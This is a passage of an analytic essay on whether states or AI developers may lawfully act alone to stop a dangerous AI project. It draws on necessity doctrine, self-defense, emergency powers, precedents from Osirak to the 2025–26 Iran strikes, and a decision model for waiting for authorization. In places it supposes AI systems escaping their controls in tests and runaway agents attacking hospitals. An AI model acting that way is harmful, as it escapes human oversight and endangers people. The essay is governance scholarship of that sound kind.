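The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, discusses the bombing in its commentary on Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity only if:

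- it was protecting an essential interest;
- that interest faced a grave and imminent peril;
- breaking its obligation was the only way to protect the interest;
- the breach did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states it wronged or of the international community;
- it had not contributed to the danger itself.

The state that makes the plea has to prove all of this, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has succeeded.

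Hungary failed to prove necessity before the International Court of Justice in 1997. It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build dams on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros, but in 1989 it stopped much of its share of the work, saying that the project would damage wetlands and Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but rejected the plea because Hungary had not shown an imminent peril, had other ways to respond and had helped create the situation.

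A government that disabled a deadly AI abroad would easily meet the first condition, since its people's survival is an essential interest. It would have more trouble showing that it had no other way to protect them. The Court said Hungary could have put gravel into the river to protect its bed and treated river water for Budapest, even though treatment would have cost more. Cooperation with other states also counts as another way, so the government would have to seek inspections first if they could happen in time. It could not assume that the host country would have agreed, because the Commission's articles require actual consent. It also could not destroy the laboratory's chips if suspending the training run would be enough.

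Whether a deployment meets the condition about other states' interests depends on what it damages. Burning the oil in a wreck destroyed little of value that its owners had not already lost. Deleting a runaway AI from rented servers in Nairobi might also do little harm, but cutting off Kenya's electricity to stop the same AI could kill hospital patients. The government responsible could reply that the AI would have killed the patients anyway, but that is true only if the government's forecast was right.

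### Whether a forecast can be imminent

Hungary feared damage that would develop slowly and that scientists could not confidently predict. The Court held that fear of a possible peril is not enough. But it added that even a distant peril can be imminent once a state has established that the peril is "certain and inevitable". By that standard, an asteroid certain to hit the earth in twenty years is an imminent peril today, while an AI with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone next week may not be.

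The Commission is somewhat more lenient and accepts some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A government could therefore argue that it has to prove only a serious risk, not that the catastrophe would have happened. This argument would be fairly strong if independent testers had watched an AI escape its controls in 10 percent of tests. It would be weaker if the 10 percent figure were one scientist's judgment and another informed scientist put the risk at 0.1 percent.

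AI agents attacking hospitals would resemble the *Torrey Canyon*, whose oil was already in the sea. A finished model that had repeatedly escaped in tests would be a less certain case, but a court could examine the tests. A half-trained model that might become uncontrollable in eight months is more like Hungary's unfinished dams.

There is good reason to limit the plea strictly, because states can abuse it. Germany pleaded necessity when it invaded Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) discusses the lasting fear of such abuse. Almost any government can find an expert with an alarming forecast. Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute, both gave the Court an impressive amount of scientific evidence, and the Court found that it could decide the case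 without saying whose science was better. If experts still disagree about an AI, the government that attacked it will probably lose, because it has to prove its case.

But this standard suits dams better than it suits AI. In 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences said that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. People can often study a dam for five years and then change how they run it, but they can't safely test whether an AI is deadly by running it for that long. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the expected loss is about 830 million lives, which seems more than enough to justify suspending one training run.

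A sensible rule would require less certainty when the measure is mild and temporary. In 1893, for example, Russia feared that hunters would exterminate a population of fur seals, so it banned sealing in part of the high seas just before the season began. It called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. A government that suspended a training run for thirty days and kept the half-finished model could make a similar case. A government that destroyed the model and the chips should need much stronger evidence, because nobody could undo the destruction if it turned out to be a mistake.

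### Whether a state that raced can plead necessity

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. Hungary had signed the dam treaty after many scientific studies, asked to slow the work in 1983, asked to speed it up in 1989 and stopped it three months later. The Court said that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had existed.

This condition is a serious obstacle for AI, because the countries best able to stop a dangerous project are mostly the ones that have raced to build advanced AI. If the United States disabled a Chinese project, for example, that project would probably be using methods that American companies helped develop, and its managers might be hurrying because they feared an American lead. The entente strategy makes the problem worse, because a coalition weakens its own plea of necessity when it races ahead so that it can later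 stop dangerous projects.

The American government might answer that China would have raced anyway. China could say the same about the United States, and if both answers were accepted, neither country would have contributed to the race between them. A better answer is that the peril comes from one reckless project and not from AI in general. If the project's managers had switched off safeguards that every other laboratory used, earlier American research might be only an incidental cause. But this answer would fail if the project were running a stolen American model that its developer had guarded badly.

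A state that wanted to keep the plea of necessity available could offer its rivals a halt on equal terms, with inspections. If they refused, the offer would be good evidence that the state had tried to reduce the danger. A state that had rejected such an offer would be in a very weak position to plead necessity.

Losing the plea does not prevent a country from acting, but it leaves the country responsible for the breach and obliged to make reparation. The condition is therefore less perverse than it may seem, even though it could deny the plea to the only country able to save everyone. Kenya, for example, has not raced anybody and could plead necessity, but it has no means of stopping the project. If a man carelessly starts a fire and breaks his neighbor's window to put it out, he should break the window and also pay for it. Similarly, a government that had helped to create the danger and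 then prevented extinction could hardly object to paying reparation.

A state whose plea succeeds may still owe compensation for the losses it caused. Article 27 leaves the question open, and Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate. Without compensation, a state could make an innocent country bear the cost of the state's own protection. The state must also resume obeying the rule when the danger ends, so the plea might cover a month's shutdown but not a permanent military lead. The Court explained that a successful plea would have spared Hungary responsibility but would not have meant that Hungary had kept its obligations. Likewise, an AI deployment that a court excused on this ground would still have been unauthorized.

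### Force and the *Caroline*

No emergency excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. The Commission's examples include the bans on aggression, genocide and torture. ICRC's *Necessity defence* explains that the plea also cannot excuse a breach of the laws of war unless those laws explicitly allow it, because they were written for emergencies. A government that bombed a data center would therefore probably have to claim self-defense.

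The usual test for that claim dates from 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a boat carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The Commission thinks the dispute was about necessity, but people still often cite it as a case of self-defense.

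Webster's test permits, at most, pre-emptive action against an attack that is about to happen. It rules out preventive action against a model that will be dangerous in eight months, even if the danger is certain, because eight months leaves plenty of time for deliberation. Some lawyers think the UN Charter is stricter and allows self-defense only after an armed attack has begun. Governments therefore have a legal reason to prefer quiet sabotage to bombs, since they can still plead necessity for sabotage that falls short of force. But sabotage also makes it harder for outsiders to find out who acted and why.

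The philosopher Michael Walzer would allow more than the law does in what he calls a supreme emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he considers Britain's decision to bomb German cities when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had hardly any other way to strike back. He thinks a danger both imminent and horrifying enough can override even the rule against deliberately killing civilians, but the leaders who give the order are still guilty of wrongdoing.

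Human extinction is horrifying enough, so here too the dispute would be about imminence. Walzer also gives this permission to political communities, not private individuals, so a company could not easily claim it. His example should also worry supporters of emergency action. He thinks the supreme emergency had passed well before the bombing reached its height, yet British bombers kept attacking German cities until the last weeks of the war.

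### What a private developer could plead

Article 25 applies only to states, so a company's engineers who broke into other people's computers would need a defense in national criminal law. The best-known American necessity defense is the "choice of evils" defense in the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that U.S. states may adopt. Engineers could use it if they believed the break-in was necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law against hacking is meant to prevent. But a judge or jury, not the engineers, decides at trial which harm is greater, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022).

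The defense also fails if the legislature has already dealt with the situation. If Congress created an agency that could order emergency shutdowns, a company that ignored the agency and acted alone probably could not plead necessity.

Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute closely follows the Model Penal Code but requires the harm to be imminent. The *Commentary on §703-302* argues that a high probability of disaster must be enough, because otherwise nobody could ever use the defense. A developer relying on a forecast could meet that standard more easily than the International Court's "certain and inevitable".

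American states differ on whether people who helped cause an emergency can plead necessity. Suppose a developer carelessly lets an AI escape, and its engineers then break into strangers' servers to delete it. In Hawaii, the engineers could not use the necessity defense against a charge that requires only carelessness, such as negligent homicide, but they might still use it against a charge of deliberate hacking. Delaware's rule, as reproduced in PocketLaw's *Justification — Choice of evils*, covers only situations that arose "through no fault of the defendant", so the engineers would probably not have the defense there against either charge.

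A developer would be unwise to count on a necessity defense. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact a general one, and that the other states restrict it heavily. A company that broke into computers across the United States could face federal charges, and a court in Lagos would apply Nigerian law.

#### An excuse is not a power

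In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court considered whether necessity can also authorize an act in advance. Internal directives let General Security Service interrogators shake suspects violently and tie them in painful positions. The government argued that necessity would excuse an interrogator who used force to find a ticking bomb, so it could also authorize the directives.

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (Barak and Kedmi, 1999), the Court was willing to assume that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity, even if the bomb would not explode for weeks, provided that the explosion was certain and nothing else could prevent it. But it held that the defense is for someone who improvises in an unforeseen situation, and cannot support standing rules for situations that officials expect. MPECCOL's *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v State of Israel* (2020) likewise reports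 that the defense was not enough to give interrogators authority in advance. Parliament would have to pass a law granting them this power.

The same reasoning counts strongly against a planned pivotal act. An engineer who finds AI agents attacking a hospital and disconnects a stranger's server is improvising, but a company that has spent two years preparing to disable its rivals, with written instructions for its staff, has had time to ask for authority. The Court's answer was to take the plan to the legislature, and a company can do that too, unless its plan depends on secrecy. The reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily penalize careful preparation, which may well make the act safer.

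A weak point of the ruling is that it lets the attorney general publish guidelines on when interrogators who claim necessity will not stand trial. An interrogator who knows beforehand that he will not face charges has something very close to permission. A government could give a favored developer the same assurance without asking its legislature.

### Powers that end

The Roman Republic had a formal emergency power for several centuries. In a crisis, a consul appointed a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, to deal with a particular danger for no more than six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and resigned after about two weeks. The system broke down when generals with loyal armies used the title. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without a time limit, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Sulla eventually resigned, but nobody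 could have forced him to. A developer that kept Soares' promise to hand over power after a pivotal act would be in much the same position.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, doubted that law could control emergency powers. He argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no constitution can describe every emergency in advance, so someone must decide when one exists, and whoever decides is the real sovereign. If he was right, the authority to declare an AI emergency would amount to the authority to rule.

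Schmitt was right that the law cannot list every emergency in advance, and no treaty can list every dangerous thing an AI might do. But one person need not decide everything, since one body can declare the emergency, another can act, and a third can end it. Schmitt also distinguished a dictator who suspends a constitution to save it from one who uses his power to create a new order. Suspending a training run for thirty days would be the first kind of dictatorship, and a permanent AI police force would be the second.

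In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to keep emergency powers from becoming permanent. A president could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. South Africa's constitution already requires 60 percent for a second extension.

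If an AI agency with forty member countries adopted Ackerman's scheme, the votes needed to continue an emergency would rise from 21 to 24, then 28, then 32. Within a year, any nine countries could end the emergency by refusing to renew it. But Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks and expected panic to fade after them. The danger from AI might grow as chips and algorithms improved, so the agency could lose its emergency powers when it needed them most. The nine countries might also include the one with the dangerous project.

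#### American powers that could reach AI

American law makes emergencies much easier to prolong. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto that decision, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

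LawAI, a legal research organization, surveyed the existing powers a president might use to control frontier AI. The most promising included export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. An emergency section of the Communications Act of 1934 looked less useful. LawAI concluded that these powers, even combined, could not provide a full system for licensing AI.

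Under the Defense Production Act, the president could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order companies that didn't meet them to prioritize other work. LawAI thinks this is unlikely, partly because no president has used the power to allocate resources since the Cold War. Another section lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects the companies from antitrust suits. Such agreements could help with the limits on speed that Amodei wants.

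In February 2026 the government threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that the government could use the act to compel the company to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Lawfare argues that a law designed for steel mills and tank factories is an awkward fit for such a dispute. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). Strengthening emergency powers for the sake of safety therefore carries a risk, because a president may use them to remove a developer's safeguards.

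The administration has asked for much less in its general policy. Under the voluntary process it announced in June, developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). None of these American powers could authorize a deployment in Nigeria.

### What an emergency rule for AI would need

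An arbitration between France and New Zealand suggests how an international rule might work. French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbor in 1985, and the two governments agreed to confine two of the agents to a Pacific island. France took both home early and pleaded distress, a defense narrower than necessity, for officials who must save lives in their care. The tribunal said that France had to show an extreme emergency that New Zealand promptly recognized or was otherwise clear, make a sincere effort to get New Zealand's consent, and return the agents once the emergency was over. It accepted that one agent's medical condition justified his removal, but it did not excuse France's failure to send him back.

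A similar rule for AI should not let the system's operator declare the emergency. A panel appointed by other people, including some from countries where the AI might act, would have to find that the evidence established the danger. If agents were already attacking hospitals, even a day's wait could be too long, so the operator might have 72 hours to take reversible steps, such as disconnecting servers or suspending a training run. It would have to notify the panel and the host government immediately.

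The power would then lapse unless the panel renewed it, by a larger majority each time. A separate court would carry out the kind of review that Buchanan and Keohane propose, so that the panel did not review its own decision. The court could also bar an operator that had misjudged the danger from using the power again. States would have to agree on all of this before an emergency, and outside bodies would have to hold the AI's keys.

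The rule should also set a final date, perhaps a year after the declaration, beyond which nobody could renew the power. Otherwise the emergency could last as long as the danger from AI, which might never end. States would have until that date to write a permanent treaty or go back to their ordinary powers. Fear of a catastrophe would give most of them a strong reason to agree, but the country running the AI might prefer to let the talks fail if it expected to keep its power anyway.

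## What past unilateral security actions achieved

Governments have often taken drastic security measures without permission from the countries they targeted or from any international body. The results are evidence about whether people who act alone get the security they want, though they can't establish whether anyone had the right to act.

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the best precedent for acting alone. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, and the Royal Navy began patrolling the West African coast the next year. By 1860 it had seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 Africans.

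For most of that time, the navy tried to act with other countries' permission. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, ruled that it had no right to search a French ship in peacetime, even to procure "an eminent good by means that are unlawful." The government therefore signed treaties, some of which it paid for, that let the navy search other countries' ships and let joint courts judge the captures.

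Brazil promised Britain in 1826 to end the slave trade and banned it in 1831, but hardly enforced the ban. In 1845, Brazil let the arrangements for searches and joint courts lapse. The British Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which let British courts hear cases against Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's participation. Britain claimed that the 1826 treaty had made the trade piracy, while Brazil's government protested that the act violated its sovereignty.

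Britain's 1845 Aberdeen Act against the Brazilian slave trade failed at first. Slavers landed about 20,000 Africans in Brazil in 1845 and about 60,000 in 1848. In June 1850 British warships began entering Brazilian waters and harbors to seize and burn slave ships, and one of them exchanged fire with a fort. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it. Landings fell to about 3,000 people in 1851 and fewer than 1,000 in 1852.

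Historians disagree about how much British naval force contributed to the end of Brazil's slave trade. Leslie Bethell gives it much of the credit, while Jeffrey Needell puts more weight on Brazilian politics. Brazil's leaders had their own reasons to act, including fear of slave revolts and a yellow fever epidemic that many people blamed on slave ships. Both probably mattered, since the British navy could burn ships but needed Brazilian officials to police a coast more than 4,000 miles long. Britain also needed American help to end the slave trade to Cuba. The United States long refused to let the British navy search its ships, so slavers flew the American flag, and the trade died out only after Washington agreed to searches in 1862.

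Brazil's objection was also unusually weak, because its government was defending a trade whose victims had never consented to it. Britain later moved from policing the sea to intervening on land. In 1851 it bombarded Lagos and replaced the ruler, citing the slave trade, and ten years later it annexed the town.

### Osirak

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981, before Iraq had started it. Israel claimed self-defense, saying Iraq would use the reactor to make atomic bombs. Its case relied on a forecast of harm, whereas the harm of the slave trade was already evident. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, but imposed no sanctions.

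Drawing on new Iraqi sources, *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) concludes that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons. By Braut-Hegghammer's account, as summarized in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the nuclear program before the attack was drifting, had inconsistent political support and relied on a reactor poorly suited to making weapons.

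Defenders of Israel's strike on Osirak reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the American job easier. Nobody can rule this out, because Saddam Hussein might have started a secret program even without the strike. But inspectors could visit Osirak, whereas they did not know about the program that replaced it. They dismantled that program after the 1991 war, under a Security Council mandate.

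Israel did better in Syria, where it destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007. Syria never rebuilt it, and had apparently depended on North Korean help that it could not easily replace. Few governments protested, and Israel said nothing publicly for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes may halt a program for a while but can drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security, especially when the target already has advanced nuclear skills. Syria had few such skills, which fits the warning, but Iraq was not very advanced in 1981 either.

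### The invasion of Iraq

In March 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. They claimed that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear program, and that earlier Security Council resolutions allowed them to use force. France, Germany and Russia objected. UN inspectors had found no such weapons and wanted several more months to look. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program.

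The 2003 invasion of Iraq overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks, so he could never again try to build weapons of mass destruction. But nearly 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the years of fighting that followed, and the Islamic State grew out of the insurgency. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2016 that the country had joined the invasion before it ran out of peaceful options. A hearing before the war, like the one Buchanan and Keohane propose, would have been useful because inspectors were already investigating the disputed facts.

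The effects on other countries are harder to judge. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programs, and supporters of the Iraq War credit the invasion, though Libya had been trying to end its isolation for years. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 and has since cited the fates of Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi as reasons to keep its weapons.

### Stopping ships by agreement

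Two months after the invasion, President George W. Bush announced a much milder measure, the Proliferation Security Initiative. In December 2002 the Spanish navy had stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo through because it had no legal grounds to seize it. Under the initiative, countries promise to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related parts, using powers they already have over their own ports, waters and ships. More than 100 countries have endorsed it. The United States also signed agreements with countries such as Panama and Liberia, where many shipowners register their vessels, so it could quickly get permission to board them.

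China, India and Indonesia have not joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, and China has questioned its legality. Outsiders cannot easily measure the initiative's results, because governments keep most interceptions secret, but it has not stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In the best-known interception, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship *BBC China* in October 2003 and found Libya-bound parts for enriching uranium. Officials disagree about whether the initiative deserves the credit, since Germany and Italy could have done the same without it.

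The initiative has had modest results, but it has started no war and has lasted more than twenty years. It has much in common with Critch's pivotal processes, because each government acts within its own jurisdiction or asks whoever has authority over the ship. It began as an American project, but its founders made it less unilateral by getting permission country by country. The initiative therefore doesn't cover countries that refuse, which may include the one with the weapons.

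### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, hitting the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Both said they were trying to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Security Council had not authorized the strikes, and Russia and China condemned them. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States began a larger war, which killed Iran's supreme leader. Most of the fighting wound down in April, but by late November they still had no settlement with Iran.

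President Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. According to MPR News' *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025), an early American intelligence assessment found that they had set it back only "a few months," which the White House called "flat-out wrong." Later estimates fall between the two. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that before the strikes, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and that afterward they raised this to between nine months and a year. In May 2026, two months into the new war, the estimate had not changed, partly because the Americans were mostly attacking conventional forces.

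So the attackers gained roughly six months. The estimate is of how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, so the six months did not start running in June 2025. The true gain could be larger. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

As a result of the strikes, the attackers lost sight of Iran's nuclear program. Before the strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked in Iran almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency still could not locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium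 stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) recounts that Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and that inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing started.

The bombing is not the only reason inspectors lack full access in Iran. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on the same day Iran declared the plant. In September 2025 Iran agreed to let inspectors back into undamaged sites, but it dropped the agreement after European governments brought back UN sanctions, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Still, the attacks gave Iran a new argument, that it need not accept full inspections while the United States threatens to bomb it. Russia and China support making inspections conditional on an end to the war.

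The attackers also have to keep deciding whether to attack again. American intelligence analysts thought in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In November Asharq Al-Awsat reported that satellite images showed Iran quickly building a fortified site inside a mountain, where work had begun six months after the first strikes. Albright's institute thinks the site may be for missiles but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Later that month Trump said that if strikes resumed, the United States would "absolutely" hit another buried site, Pickaxe Mountain, although it had seen no real activity there (Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026).

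The war also harmed people far from Iran who had no say in it. Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis. A bus driver in Nairobi, for example, presumably paid more for fuel.

Without the strikes, Iran might have had a bomb by now, or it might have kept its uranium where inspectors could count it. American agencies believe Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, so even those with the best intelligence were guessing at what its leaders would decide.

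### Evidence from larger studies

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that attacks were more likely when the two countries had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic and when the countries' foreign policies diverged. Other researchers later reran the analysis and got the same estimate for past violent conflict, so that result is not a calculation error. But it depends on a small number of attacks. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts a little over a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities.

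This research explains when countries attack nuclear programs, but not whether the attacks work. It does show that countries attack the programs of their worst enemies, which makes effectiveness hard to measure. Those enemies may be the most likely to keep trying to build a bomb whether or not they are attacked. If so, a simple comparison of attacked programs with others would make attacks look less effective than they are.

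Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers who felt seriously threatened. A developer that expects human extinction is similarly unlikely to be deterred by a critical resolution, so a rule requiring authorization would need more than disapproval to enforce it.

Authorization could still matter by winning public support. Researchers usually test this by describing the same imaginary military action to randomly chosen groups and telling only some that an international body approved it. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) combined such an experiment, about an American intervention in East Timor, with an analysis of existing surveys. The researchers argue that approval works like a second medical opinion, reassuring people who don't fully trust the president's judgment. Dustin Tingley and Michael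 Tomz (2012) found that the Security Council's backing makes Americans more willing to support military action. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to American foreign policy elites, because earlier research had mostly ignored the people who influence these decisions directly.

Polling on the 2003 invasion of Iraq gives some idea of how much Security Council approval affects public support for a war. Days before the invasion, nearly 60 percent of Americans told Gallup they supported invading within a week or two. Support fell to 54 percent if the Security Council rejected a resolution, and to 47 percent if the government did not ask for a vote. Once the war began, support rose to about 70 percent without any new resolution. The political scientist Sarah Maxey argues that such early surges of support in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars,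 along with deference to the president, allowed institutional changes that were later hard to reverse.

The polls and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, mostly among citizens of the country that would be attacking. Iraqis could have viewed the Security Council's approval quite differently. The results suggest that a government may find it easier to act with authorization, but its voters will often forgive it for acting without it.

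### How far the record applies to AI

No actor in these cases gained a lasting advantage over everyone else. Britain came closest because nobody could challenge its navy, but it still needed help from Brazilian officials and American consent. Iraq and Iran could hide their programs after attacks because the attackers could not watch everything. A company or coalition with far better AI than anyone else might be able to watch every large data center and stop anyone from rebuilding. Using AI this way might work better than the strikes on Iraq or Iran did, but outsiders would also lose the means of resistance that limited earlier powers.

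A raid would also be less useful against a finished AI model than against uranium. An engineer can copy the model in minutes and store it in another country, whereas Iran's missing uranium is heavy and nobody can duplicate it. But large AI projects need chips that only a few companies can make, so an attacker that ruined the chips and cut off new supplies might delay a project for longer than Israel delayed Iraq.

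The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Delaying Iran's nuclear program by six months will mean little if diplomats make no progress. The same delay to a deadly AI could matter enormously if researchers were close to making such systems safe, but very little if competitors used the time to catch up. An attacker might also accept a poor chance of success if the alternative were extinction, which was never at stake at Osirak.

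In other respects, the comparison is close. If someone sabotages an AI project, its engineers will still know how to build the AI, and their government will have a new reason to fund them and keep them hidden. Foreign intelligence agencies may misjudge an unfinished AI as badly as they misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2003. A laboratory that now admits outside evaluators may shut them out, as Iran did with its inspectors, if it thinks their reports will help someone choose a target.

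## Whether waiting for authorization raises the risk of catastrophe

The strikes on Iran in 2025 seem to have gained the attackers roughly six months. A developer that asked for permission to stop a deadly AI could easily wait that long for an answer while other people's projects continued. If one of those projects caused a catastrophe in the meantime, the people it had asked might all die before they could answer. Supporters of acting alone can therefore argue that requiring permission is itself dangerous. Whether they are right depends mainly on how dangerous each month of waiting is and how much safer permission would make the act.

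### An illustrative model

Suppose the developer has an AI that it thinks can stop every dangerous project. It can act tonight, or it can ask an international body and act once the body agrees. Four numbers describe the choice:

- h is the chance each month that somebody else's AI causes a catastrophe while the developer waits;
- u is the chance that the act fails disastrously if the developer goes ahead without authorization;
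- a is the same chance if the developer has authorization;
- m is the number of months it takes to get authorization.

If the developer acts tonight, the world avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − u. If it waits, the world first has to get through m months, and then the authorized act has to go well. Waiting is safer as long as

(1 − a)(1 − h)^m > 1 − u.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the developer acts without authorization (u) and 4 percent if it acts with authorization (a). Acting tonight then gives the world a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If each month of waiting carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe (h), waiting six months for authorization raises that chance to about 93 percent, and waiting is the better choice as long as authorization takes less than about 13 months. If h is 2 percent, a six-month wait lowers the chance to about 85 percent, and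 waiting is better only if authorization takes less than about 3 months.

Authorization could make the act safer because outside reviewers may catch a mistake in the plan. Governments that have agreed to the act are also less likely to mistake it for an attack and retaliate, and they can prepare their hospitals for the loss of a data center. The table holds a at 4 percent and shows how much the answer changes with u.

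| Chance that the unauthorized act fails (u) | Break-even if h is 0.5 percent | Break-even if h is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 10 percent | 13 months | 3 months |
| 20 percent | 36 months | 9 months |
| 50 percent | 130 months | 32 months |

The last row is close to the limit of what Yudkowsky said he would accept, and it seems to imply that he should wait for years. He could reply that a vote by officials doesn't make an AI any easier to control. If authorization lowered the risk only from 50 percent to 45, the break-even wait at 2 percent a month would fall from 32 months to less than 5. So the case for waiting depends on the authorizing body actually improving the plan.

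Nobody knows the true numbers. No one has ever carried out a pivotal act, with or without permission, so there are no failures to count. A year without catastrophe is weak evidence about h, because the chance of such a year is 94 percent if h is 0.5 percent and still 78 percent if h is 2 percent. The developer would also make its own estimates, and one that wanted to act would be tempted to put h too high and u too low.

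### What the model leaves out

The monthly risk may change over time. If it started at 0.5 percent and doubled every four months as AI improved, the break-even would come after about 7 months instead of 13. Better defenses could lower the risk and delay the break-even.

The model also assumes that the body eventually gives permission, but the body might refuse. A refusal would prevent a disaster if the plan was bad, but if it was good, the developer would have waited for nothing and the danger would continue.

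Acting without authorization also takes time. One reader of Critch's first post pointed out that even a brilliant AI would need factories and parts before it could do much in the physical world. Electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took a year or more during the chip shortage. If a developer needed six months to prepare and asked for permission on the first day, waiting for an answer would delay it only if the answer took more than six months. But asking would reveal the plan, and the projects it was meant to stop could use the warning to hide.

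Finally, the model measures only whether a catastrophe happens. An act that saves everyone scores the same whether it leaves them free or leaves one company in charge forever.

### When several developers could act

Another reader of Critch's post asked whether there was any reason to expect AI teams to be systematically biased when deciding whether to act or wait. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that there is a problem even without such bias, because when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether someone acts. In one of its examples, each of twenty countries could cool the whole planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the harms and releases the particles, cooling the planet for everyone.

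Suppose five developers could each carry out a pivotal act that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one acts. With twenty developers, that chance is 88 percent. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, can arise even when no developer is selfish or reckless.

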